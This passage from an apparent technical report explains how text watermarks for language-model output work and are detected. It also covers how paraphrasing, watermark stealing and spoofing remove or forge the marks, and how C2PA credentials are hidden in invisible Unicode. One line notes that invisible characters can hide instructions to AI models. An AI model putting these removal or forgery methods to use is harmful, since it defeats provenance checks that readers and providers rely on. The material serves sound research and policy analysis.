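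To check a text, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds what chance would produce. For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a writer who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, then *z* = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. About 1 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

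Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text with *z* above 4, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They had OPT-1.3B, a small model, continue news articles for 200 tokens with δ = 2. The detector caught 98.4% of these texts, which averaged 159.5 green tokens. It typically missed texts in which the model repeated memorised text.

Unlike in a log search, the false positive rate doesn't rise as the provider generates more text. But the formula assumes that each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one coincidence. The detector should count each repeated pair only once.

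The main drawback is that the bonus changes how the model writes. Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%, and each word is equally likely to be green or red. Averaged over all possible lists, a bonus of δ = 2 lowers the probability of "overcast" to about 65%. A smaller bonus would change the text less but make the mark harder to detect.

### Aaronson's scheme

The watermark that Aaronson developed at OpenAI in 2022 leaves these averages alone. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, set out the method and its proofs, which they credit to Aaronson and Kirchner. For every token in the vocabulary, the key and the window produce a number *r* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

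*r*^(1/*p*),

where *p* is the token's probability. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so an unlikely token needs a very high *r* to win.

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.7 and gets *r* = 0.40, while "grey" has a probability of 0.3 and gets *r* = 0.80. Their values are 0.40^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.27 and 0.80^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48, so the software picks "grey". With a different window or key, "grey" might get *r* = 0.60, which would lower its value to about 0.18, and the software would pick "overcast".

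With two tokens, it is easy to show that each one wins as often as it should. Let token A have probability *p* and token B have 1 − *p*. A wins when *r*_A^(1/*p*) is larger than *r*_B^(1/(1 − *p*)), which is the same as

*r*_B < *r*_A^((1 − *p*)/*p*).

Since *r*_B is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this for a given *r*_A is simply the right-hand side. Averaging over all values of *r*_A gives

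∫₀¹ *r*^((1 − *p*)/*p*) d*r* = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*p* + 1) = *p*.

So across all possible keys, A is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The same holds for a vocabulary of any size.

The detector recomputes *r* for each token that appears in the text and adds up

*S* = −∑ ln(1 − *r*ₜ).

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average, and the exact distribution of the total is known, so the provider can calculate the threshold for any false positive rate. Marked text scores higher because tokens with a high *r* are more likely to be chosen. A chosen token that had a probability of one half adds 1.5 on average, and one that had a probability of one tenth adds about 2.9. A marked text with 200 choices between two equally likely tokens would average 300 points, compared with 200 for unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is about 14, so the two averages are about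 seven standard deviations apart.

This method reduces variety because the same probabilities, key and window always produce the same token. Asking the same question again produces the same answer, so a user who doesn't like it can't get another by clicking "regenerate". If a phrase recurs within an answer, the same numbers recur too, which can make the model repeat itself in a loop.

### SynthID's tournament

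*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament while keeping some ordinary randomness.

In the paper's illustration, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and a likely token can appear several times among them. The key and the window determine three scores for every token in the vocabulary, each 0 or 1. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the token with the higher first score in each pair advances. A random draw settles ties. The software then pairs the four winners and compares their second scores, and it compares the last two candidates by their third scores. The winner becomes the next token.

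In a single round of the 70/30 choice between "overcast" and "grey", the two words have the same score half the time, and "overcast" keeps its 70% chance. A quarter of the time, "overcast" has the higher score and loses only if both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. In the remaining quarter, "grey" has the higher score and "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 0.7², or 49%. The weighted average of these chances is again 70%.

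Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds and a window of four tokens. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate each round's effect on the probabilities directly. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) gives the formula for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. One round changes the probability of a token *w* from *P*(*w*) to

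*P*(*w*) × (*P*(*w*) + 2 × total probability of the tokens with lower scores).

The software applies this 30 times and draws a token from the result. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this made generation 0.57% slower.

The detector averages the scores of all tokens across all rounds. With scores of 0 and 1, unmarked text averages 0.5. When two tokens are equally likely, the first round raises the winner's average score to 0.625. Later rounds add less because each one reduces the randomness left in the choice of token. Google also developed a detector that is trained on examples to weight each round and can return no verdict when the result is uncertain. Sander and colleagues did not use this detector in their tests because it has no controlled false positive rate and depends on the kind of text Google trained it on.

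### What "undistorted" means

Researchers call a watermark *undistorted*, or distortion-free, if it preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys. Aaronson's scheme and the two-candidate tournament meet this definition, but the green list doesn't. In an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's report about its watermark, gave the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%.

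A provider, however, uses one particular key rather than the average of all keys, so "warm" has a probability of either 70% or 30% every time the same window comes up. This is why an undistorted mark can still reduce variety. For the same reason, an outsider without the key may be able to detect the mark by asking the model similar questions many times and looking for words that appear too consistently. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that such a test clearly detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models.

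Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several strengths of the guarantee. The weakest covers each token separately, but the probabilities of whole answers can still change because a repeated window reuses the same numbers. To protect a whole answer, the software can turn the watermark off whenever a window repeats within that answer, as Google does in Gemini. To protect a series of answers, the software must also remember the windows from earlier answers, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

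These guarantees don't make an answer correct. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a broken line of code, a distortion-free watermark keeps that chance at 1% on average. But in Aaronson's scheme, a user who gets the error may get it again on every retry.

### Whether readers notice

Google ran the largest test of quality in Gemini. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model and were well within chance. Google also had raters compare answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and they showed no significant preference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

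The Gemini test shows that the watermark didn't noticeably annoy ordinary users. It is a weaker test of accuracy, because the rates cover only responses that users chose to rate, and users often can't tell whether an answer is right.

When Anthropic announced its watermark, the most prominent public objection was that it would unavoidably make code worse, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The best published evidence on code comes from Meta's tests of TextSeal, a watermark based on Aaronson's. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.0% without the watermark and 93.3% with it. With more random sampling, the rates were 98.2% and 94.5%.

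Sander and colleagues, who ran these tests, found that in every program that failed only with the watermark, the model had reasoned soundly but left out a standard import line. When they repeated some benchmarks with other keys and random seeds, the scores varied as much as they did between marked and unmarked text. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for the drop, although the drop was about the same size in both tests. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 70.6% with and without the watermark in the first test, and 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it in the second.

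For ordinary prose, Meta had three people judge each of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, with one answer in each pair watermarked. The watermarked answer won 643 times, the unwatermarked one won 620 times, and the rest were ties.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

All these schemes need the model to have a choice. *Entropy* measures how much choice it has:

*H* = −∑ *p* log₂ *p*,

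where the sum runs over all the possible next tokens. Two equally likely words give one bit of entropy. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, and the random numbers hardly ever change which word wins. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, prove that no undistorted watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from the model's choice. A better algorithm can come closer to that limit but can't exceed it.

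Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". "2 + 2 =" likewise has to be followed by "4". Code contains many such forced tokens, because a program may fail if one symbol changes. Comments and variable names can still vary, so code carries some watermark signal, but less per line than an essay.

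A small loss of freedom can greatly increase the amount of text that the detector needs. In Aaronson's scheme, let *e* be the average amount by which a marked token's score exceeds 1. A marked text of *T* tokens then scores about *T* × *e* points above unmarked text, whose standard deviation is √*T*. For a typical marked text to be four standard deviations above the average,

*T* ≥ (4 / *e*)².

If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, *e* = 0.5 and 64 tokens are enough. If only one token in ten offers that choice and the rest are forced, *e* falls to 0.05 and the detector needs 6,400 tokens, a hundred times as many. The forced tokens add random variation to the score but no evidence.

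A detector that could identify which tokens had been free could ignore the others and would need only about 640 tokens. TextSeal's detector approximates this by running a small language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, then giving predictable tokens less weight. In Meta's tests, the typical marked text had a score that unmarked text would reach by chance about one time in 60,000. With the weighting, that fell to about one in 1.6 million, but running the small model makes detection take about 16 times as long per token.

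When someone asks a chatbot to correct only the grammar, the model outputs the whole text again, but almost every token is forced because it copies the original. The watermark can therefore appear only in the corrections, and Anthropic says these may be too few to register. This makes a watermark fairer than an output log to people who only had their spelling checked. It has the same effect as Song and Shahabi's rule against counting very likely passages, without anyone having to store the prompt. This applies only to light editing. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries the mark even though a person had all the ideas.

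The amount of choice also depends on the model and its settings. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and training on human feedback can make them more certain still. The 98.4% that the green-list detector achieved on OPT-1.3B is therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. Developers can also change the *temperature*, which controls how varied a model's choices are. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so there are no choices in which to embed an undistorted watermark. For six older Claude models, Anthropic warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings.

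### The marks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use

Anthropic describes its mark as a version of SynthID-Text. It compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can later recognise the game. Anthropic hasn't said how many tournament rounds it uses, and it gives the length of its window only as "a few words". It reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests but gives no figures. The published evidence on whether the mark affects Claude's quality therefore comes mainly from Google's tests on other models.

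OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, combines ideas from both early schemes. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how it works. The software uses the key and the window to divide the vocabulary into blocks, like a green list that can have more than two colours. It also uses them to fill a table with random numbers, with one row per block and several columns, and to select one column. It then makes blocks with high numbers in that column more likely. It sets these changes for all the columns at once, so that each block keeps its original probability on average. It then draws a token at random from the adjusted probabilities.

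The size of the adjustment depends on an *entropy budget*, the share of the model's freedom at each token that the watermark may use up. A budget of zero leaves no mark, and a larger budget makes the mark stronger and repeated answers more alike. Li told 樊 that earlier schemes had similar controls, but that it was hard to tell how much freedom a given setting used up. He added that OpenAI would have to retune the budget for Chinese, because settings that work for English don't transfer directly.

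textGrain's detector looks up the table entry for each token and adds up scores much as Aaronson's does. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who are not among textGrain's developers, proved that it has a smaller range than Aaronson's scheme when the text is very predictable. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 1 − Δ at every step of a text with *n* tokens. As texts get longer, Aaronson's mark stays detectable until Δ shrinks to about 1/*n*, while textGrain's disappears at about 1/√*n*. For 400 tokens, these limits would be 0.25% and 5%. The theorem describes very long texts and a table with a fixed number of columns, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that textGrain may have more trouble with code and formulas. Adding columns reduces the disadvantage.

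According to Rijo, OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but has published no figures for the comparison. The company plans to release the software as open source, which would let others check the claim.

Meta's TextSeal, published in May 2026, restores variety to Aaronson's scheme by using two keys and choosing between them at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key produced a token, so it computes the score under both and takes a weighted average. When both keys are used equally often, this averaging lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2, so the detector needs about twice as much text. TextSeal2, published in October, avoids this loss by combining the two keys into one set of random numbers and mixing in fresh randomness for variety.

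TextSeal also looks for marked passages within longer documents, a problem that log search shares. Its detector tests overlapping stretches of text as well as the whole, and raises its threshold to allow for the extra tests. Sander and colleagues put a 400-token marked answer into unmarked Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working beyond about 4,000 tokens, but the search still found the answer in a 12,000-token document. In an 8,000-token document, the search also found the answer when they split it into three pieces, but not five.

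The ranking of watermarks depends on the model, the length of the text and the settings, and each company's tests tend to favour its own mark. Google found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, especially in predictable text. In May, Meta's team reported that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of variety. In October, Meta's TextSeal2 paper reported that SynthID-Text beat TextSeal on a smaller model and shorter answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and equal variety, the detectors identified 89% of 200-token answers marked with SynthID-Text, 81% with TextSeal and 91% with TextSeal2, while textGrain tied with SynthID-Text.

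Detection also depends on how the provider speeds up its service. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, replacing the first one it rejects. If the software draws the replacement with a different key, the mark becomes patchy. In Meta's tests, this lowered detection of SynthID-Text from 89% to 50% and of TextSeal from 81% to 71%, while TextSeal2, which was designed for this problem, kept 89%. Google has described an alternative that preserves the signal but may slow generation. Detection rates may therefore be lower for a commercial chatbot than in laboratory tests without speculative decoding.

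On 2 December 2026, the French company Mistral published another variant of Aaronson's scheme that uses several hidden sets of keys. Its paper, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and includes computer-checked proofs.

### Marks that carry a message

The watermarks above carry no data beyond their presence, so engineers call them *zero-bit* marks, or one-bit marks if they count the yes-or-no answer. A *multi-bit* mark can also carry data, such as a model's version number or a user's account number.

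One simple way to write a bit is to use the random numbers *r* for a 0 and their mirror images, 1 − *r*, for a 1. Both sets are equally random, so the mark stays undistorted. The detector tests both sets and picks the one that fits the text better. *MirrorMark* (2026) and *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) develop more efficient methods, and WorldCup builds on SynthID's tournament.

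The bits of the message have to share the available entropy. Twenty bits are enough to number about a million accounts, but if a 400-token passage is divided equally among them, the detector has only 20 tokens for reading each bit. Giving every account its own key has a similar limit. The detector would have to try a million keys, and to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each test could have a rate of only about one in 100 million. By the earlier formula, that requires almost six times as much text as a single test at 1%.

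A watermark that contained an account number would also put a hidden identifier in everything a person writes with a chatbot. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation.

### Secret keys and public keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a provider can either publish its detector or keep it private and answer queries. With a published key, a freelance writer could check a text without asking anyone's permission or sending the text to the provider. But in the schemes above, the same key is used to write and detect the mark, so anyone who has it can see which words raise the score and use them to remove or forge the mark.

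TextSeal uses two keys, so the provider can publish one to let anyone run a weaker test and keep the other secret for a full check. Someone who uses the public key to tamper with the text can't predict how the changes will affect the secret signal, so a mismatch between the public and secret signals would suggest manipulation. In TextSeal2, the public test's signal is weaker by a factor of about √2, so the test needs roughly twice as much text. A provider could also give each of several organisations its own key and find out whose had leaked. Each additional key would weaken the test that an organisation can run alone, but not the full test, which uses all the keys.

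Digital signatures solve this problem for files by using a secret key to sign and a different, public key to verify, but they are hard to fit into prose. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which the model would have to encode in its word choices and the verifier would have to recover without error. A short answer doesn't have enough entropy for that, and fixing a typo could make the signature invalid.

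## What editing and forgery do to a watermark

The detection rates above are mostly for unedited text, but people also edit a chatbot's answers to improve them or to hide where they came from. OpenAI's October 2026 tests of textGrain covered both unedited and edited text.

The detection rates given earlier, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, were for unedited passages on psychology. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", according to Rijo, because a proof leaves the model few choices of wording. OpenAI also tested 400-token texts after replacing some of the words with synonyms. 樊 reports that the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were replaced. All these figures are for a target false positive rate of 1%.

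Translation mostly removes the mark, because it replaces every token. The translated text carries a watermark only if the model that translated it adds its own. In August 2024, OpenAI said that its earlier, unreleased watermark withstood paraphrasing, but that translating the text or having another model rewrite it made evasion "trivial", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarks as early technology "with significant limitations".

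### Why a few edits do so much damage

The detector scores each token with random numbers that it computes from the key and the preceding window. If an editor replaces one word, the detector also computes the wrong numbers for the tokens that follow, until the new word has left the window. With a window of *h* tokens, one edit can therefore spoil *h* + 1 scores. If an editor changes a share *f* of the tokens, scattered at random, the share of positions that still carry the signal is about

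*s* = (1 − *f*)^(*h* + 1).

The spoiled positions add random variation but no evidence, so if a fraction *s* of the signal remains, detection requires about 1/*s*² times as much text for the same statistical confidence. With a window of three tokens, changing one token in ten leaves 66% of the signal, and detection requires 2.3 times as much text. Changing one in four leaves 32%, so it takes about 4,000 tokens of edited text to match 400 tokens of unedited text.

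OpenAI's figures fit this simple model well. The table shows the other rates the model predicts for two window lengths, starting from the 92% rate for unedited text and assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked texts are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Share changed | Predicted, two-token window | Predicted, three-token window | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 55% | 66% |
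| 25% | 23% | 13% | 17% |

The location of the edits also matters. If an editor rewrote only the last quarter of a passage, almost three quarters of the scores would be unchanged, and the same calculation gives a detection rate of about 68%.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also treat an edited position as one that has lost its link to the key, and they use this assumption to compare textGrain with Aaronson's scheme. When the model has plenty of choice, both marks have the same limit. In a text of *n* tokens, the share of positions that survive editing has to be above roughly 1/√*n*, or 5% for 400 tokens. When the text is predictable, textGrain needs more surviving positions than Aaronson's scheme. In a 10,000-token document where the most likely token always has a probability of about 90%, Aaronson's mark could stay detectable until only about 3% of positions survived, while textGrain's would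 need about 10%. Aaronson's scheme has this advantage only with a more sophisticated detector. If the detector just adds up the scores, as providers' detectors usually do, both marks become undetectable at about the same point. These percentages are rough because they come from theorems about very long texts.

### What paraphrasing does

Early tests of paraphrasing gave more encouraging results. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues ran watermarked text from GPT2-XL through their paraphraser, DIPPER. The detection rate for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list fell from 100% to 57%, but a log search still found almost all of the texts. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues then tested their watermark against paraphrasing by people as well as programs. After strong human paraphrasing, the watermark was detectable after an average of 800 tokens,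 or about 600 words, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. People who reword a text tend to keep some of its phrases, and phrases longer than the window preserve some of the signal.

Those experiments used models whose word choices were probably much less predictable than those of current chatbots. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports newer tests at Meta. The researchers watermarked answers that averaged 360 tokens and had a smaller model paraphrase each one without any information about the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 70% of the paraphrased texts with Aaronson's mark, 82% with TextSeal's and 90% with the green list.

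When Milis and colleagues replaced only 10% of the words, the detector missed 1.5%, 7% and 9% of the texts. OpenAI's detector missed 34% after a similar amount of editing, even though it allowed more false positives. One likely reason is that Milis and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, at a setting that makes its answers varied and leaves plenty of room for a watermark. OpenAI's entropy budget may also make textGrain weaker before any editing. Results from small research models therefore probably overstate how much editing a commercial watermark can withstand.

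Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report, told 樊 that the mark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI output unchanged and will work poorly on carefully reworded text.

### Two theoretical limits

Two results from 2023 suggest that better engineering can only help so much. The first is Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, which also covers watermarked text after paraphrasing. For any test, the chance of a positive result on one kind of text can exceed the chance on another by at most the total variation distance *TV* between them. It follows that

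detection rate ≤ false positive rate + *TV*,

where *TV* compares the paraphrased text with human writing. If *TV* is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the paraphrased texts, even if it has the key.

The bound restricts detection only when *TV* is small, and watermarks are designed to make it large. Marked text can read exactly like human writing yet be statistically very different to someone who has the key. The difference accumulates with length, so a pattern too faint to be useful in one paragraph can be conclusive in a long report. A paraphraser therefore has to remove nearly all of the pattern before the bound guarantees that detection fails. Krishna and colleagues replied that the bound doesn't apply to a log search.

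In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a more general result. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the text noticeably worse, and they show that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a reasonable number of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

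In the proof, an attacker makes a long series of small changes to the text, rejecting any that spoil the answer. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all good answers and no longer depends on the one the model gave. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all good answers, so it will probably miss the edited text.

The first assumption is plausible, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The second is harder to verify. Small changes might not be able to turn one good legal argument into a very different one without producing nonsense along the way. But Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the method on three real watermarks, including the green list, and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

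This argument is also a problem for logs. If the final text no longer depends on the model's answer, a search by meaning can't connect the two, unless all good answers to the question are alike. In practice, though, few people need such a thorough method to evade a watermark, because a single paraphrase often worked in Milis and colleagues' tests.

### Forging a mark

A forged watermark makes a provider look responsible for text that its model did not generate. *MarkSec* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on watermarks, distinguishes forgery and removal from *stealing*, which means working out part of the secret pattern. Attackers can use what they learn by stealing to make forgery and removal more effective.

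In the simplest forgery, which requires no stealing, someone takes a marked answer and changes a few words to reverse its meaning, or adds hate speech to it. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) calls this a *piggyback* attack. With a window of three tokens, adding the word "not" to a 400-token answer affects about four scores, or 1% of the total. A watermark that survives honest corrections will also survive this change. A watermark detector has no original to compare the altered text with, but a provider that also keeps a log could produce the original answer.

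Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that outsiders can also learn a watermark's pattern. They collected answers from a watermarked model and looked for words it used unusually often after certain other words. For less than $50, they could forge or remove marks that researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate above 80%. All the schemes they attacked were variants of the green list.

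Later researchers trained models to imitate watermarks. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark, an effect researchers had hoped to use to detect unauthorised copying of a model. *DITTO* (2025) uses it for forgery, so that a detector attributes the trained model's output to the original model. A developer who trains a model on a chatbot's answers might cause the same misattribution by accident. *RLSpoofer* (2026) needs only a limited number of human texts paired with watermarked rewrites, and exposed what its developers call critical vulnerabilities across six watermarking schemes.

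Watermarks protect writers from one kind of framing that is possible with logs. If someone has a chatbot paraphrase a student's essay, only the paraphrase carries the watermark. To frame the student with a watermark, the accuser would have to alter the essay itself, and the student could refute the accusation with the submitted file.

### The length of the window

A mark is easier to learn if its window is short. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) proposes the shortest possible window, with a single green list for every position. A changed word then spoils only its own score, whereas with a one-token window it would also spoil the next. The paper proves that this makes the fixed list twice as robust to edits. But an attacker then has only one list to learn, while a longer window gives each combination of preceding tokens its own random numbers, and most combinations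 are rare.

Milis and colleagues learned the pattern from collected output and could then forge the mark on most texts with a two-token window, but on at most 3% with a three-token window. By the formula above, 66% of the signal survives a 10% edit with the longer window, down from 73%. That seems a good trade, at least against this kind of attack.

The same conflict applies to other ways of marking text. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study written for the European Commission, concludes that marks that survive substantial editing can be forged, while marks that nobody can forge, such as a digital signature in a file's metadata, are easy to remove. Puccetti recommends using both kinds for general-purpose text, but notes that a forger could strip the signature and then alter the watermarked words.

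### Defences against forgery

Several teams have tried to reduce this trade-off. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) reports gains of 82% to 92% in resistance to forgery and 9% to 13% in resistance to removal, compared with a green-list scheme that uses a four-token window. *DualGuard* (2025) targets piggyback attacks by adding two marks that stay consistent in harmless text and diverge when someone inserts malicious content. Other researchers train the watermarking software to respond to changes in meaning but not to rewording. Li considers marks based on meaning promising, along with detectors that combine the watermark with other statistical signs of AI writing, but told 樊 that both still face technical problems.

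Milis and colleagues tested whether TextSeal's two keys could expose forgery if the provider made one public and kept the other private. For each token, the provider subtracts the private key's score from the public key's score. In an untouched text, a difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Edits guided by the public key make the two keys' total scores diverge. To check whether the gap between the totals could be due to chance, software randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often their sum is at least as extreme as the original.

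One experiment measured how much different kinds of detector help attackers when there is no secret second key. Forgers who could see every token's score and changed 10% of the words in human-written answers could put Aaronson's watermark on 56% of them. When the detector returned only yes or no, they succeeded with 0.3%. A detector that returned a precise probability was about as dangerous as one that showed every score, because an attacker could estimate a token's score by removing the token and seeing how the probability changed.

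Access to a yes-or-no detector raised people's success rate in removing the TextSeal watermark by paraphrasing from 82% to 93%, because they could try stronger paraphrases until one passed. This advantage disappeared when the open detector used only one of two keys and the provider checked the text again with both.

With the second key, the provider also caught most forgers who pushed the public score as high as they could. More careful forgers stopped before the gap became obvious and got 45% of their texts past both of the provider's tests. This weakens the case for publishing a key, since anyone who has it can compute every token's score. On this evidence, a provider that wants to let the public check texts should run a yes-or-no service on one key and keep both keys secret.

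People would then have to trust the provider's answers. *DHMark* (2026) mentions one remedy, PVMark, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a provider ran its private detector correctly without revealing the key. DHMark itself is a public-key scheme meant to let anyone verify a mark while only the provider can create one. The paper claims only that a positive result shows the text contains evidence authorised by the provider. The result doesn't show that the provider's model wrote the whole document, because someone could have added a sentence to a marked text.

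## Signed credentials and registries of human writing

A digital signature is too long to hide in the word choices of a short answer, but publishers and authors can sign their work by storing the signature in a file alongside the text. Unlike logs and watermarks, which help readers recognise a model's text, a signature helps them recognise text that a known person or organisation vouches for. Signing doesn't require AI companies' cooperation, so it works whichever models other people use.

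### Signing an article

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit is the *manifest*, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any AI involvement.

Suppose a newspaper signs an article. Its software first computes a hash of the text:

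*h* = H(text).

It then writes a manifest *M* that contains *h* and statements such as the paper's name and whether AI helped with the article. Finally, it signs the manifest with a secret key:

σ = Sign(secret key, *M*).

The newspaper publishes the manifest *M* and signature σ with the article, along with a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the newspaper. A reader's software checks the certificate, uses the public key to verify that σ is a valid signature for *M*, and hashes the article again to check that the result equals *h*. Adding a comma to the article changes its hash, and altering the manifest makes the signature invalid.

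*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that anyone can verify a C2PA manifest, but that detaching one from its content is trivial. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the secret key, so a valid one is far stronger evidence than a watermark detector's score.

The weakness is that the manifest is stored separately from the text. E-books and Word documents are ZIP archives, and under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software stores the manifest as another file inside the archive. Copying a paragraph into an email therefore doesn't copy the manifest.

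### Credentials in invisible characters

Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, lets software hide the manifest among the characters so that credentials can travel with copied text. The software uses *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally follow another character and choose its appearance, such as the colour or black-and-white version of a heart. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of these selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector.

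The hidden block goes at the end of the text. It starts with a code that spells "C2PATXT", so software can find it, followed by a version number and the manifest's length. To verify the article, software removes the block and hashes what is left. It first converts the text to a standard form, because programs can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. This conversion doesn't undo other automatic changes. If an email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, the hash changes and the copy fails the check, even though nobody deliberately altered it.

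The block can also be longer than the article. A 5,000-byte manifest would add more than 5,000 invisible characters to a 500-word article, which has about 3,000 visible ones.

According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 also lets programmers put the manifest, or a link to it, in a source code comment, and lets web publishers put it in a page's header. In both cases, a reader who copies the words on the screen doesn't copy the credential. A publisher can also keep its manifests in an online repository, which C2PA suggests for formats that can't hold them. The repository then has to match the copied text to its records, as an output log does, though a newspaper's archive is much smaller than a chatbot's and already public.

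### What removes them

Encypher, which sells related services, says the invisible characters survive copy and paste, but that depends on which part of the text someone copies. Someone who copies only the first three paragraphs leaves the characters behind. Copying only the last paragraph may capture the whole credential, but its hash won't match the shortened text.

Whether a credential survives copying also depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test in which all 130 invisible characters survived on Reddit, LinkedIn and Wikipedia pages. Copying from a PDF preserved between 0 and 20, depending on the program, and ChatGPT's interface preserved 32. These were not C2PA credentials, which are much longer, but a signature is useless if even one byte is lost. Removing a credential deliberately takes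 no skill, since Encypher's software returns a copy of the text without it when it reads one.

The scheme has also annoyed the people who maintain Unicode. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. They suspect EU law made the matter urgent. The Code of Practice does ask for signed metadata, and the news industry's standards body considers C2PA the only current technology that meets this requirement, according to Emerging Europe's *Europe’s AI labelling rules arrive* (2026).

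In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a rule for Unicode 18.0 in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. Under the rule, software should show misplaced selectors as missing characters, which usually appear as empty boxes. The reason is that attackers can use invisible text to hide things from users, including instructions to AI models. Every selector in a C2PA block would count as misplaced, so software that followed the rule would show about 5,000 empty boxes at the end of the article above, which few publishers would accept.

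### Searching the web for the same words

A reader can still search the web for a passage after its credential is lost. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* asks NIST, the American standards agency, to advise platforms on making this search easy. A reader would highlight a passage and click "learn more about this text". A panel would then show any watermark or signed metadata under "Origin Information" and other web pages containing exactly the same text under "Matches". The memo calls these matches *fuzzy provenance* because a match only loosely indicates where the text came from.

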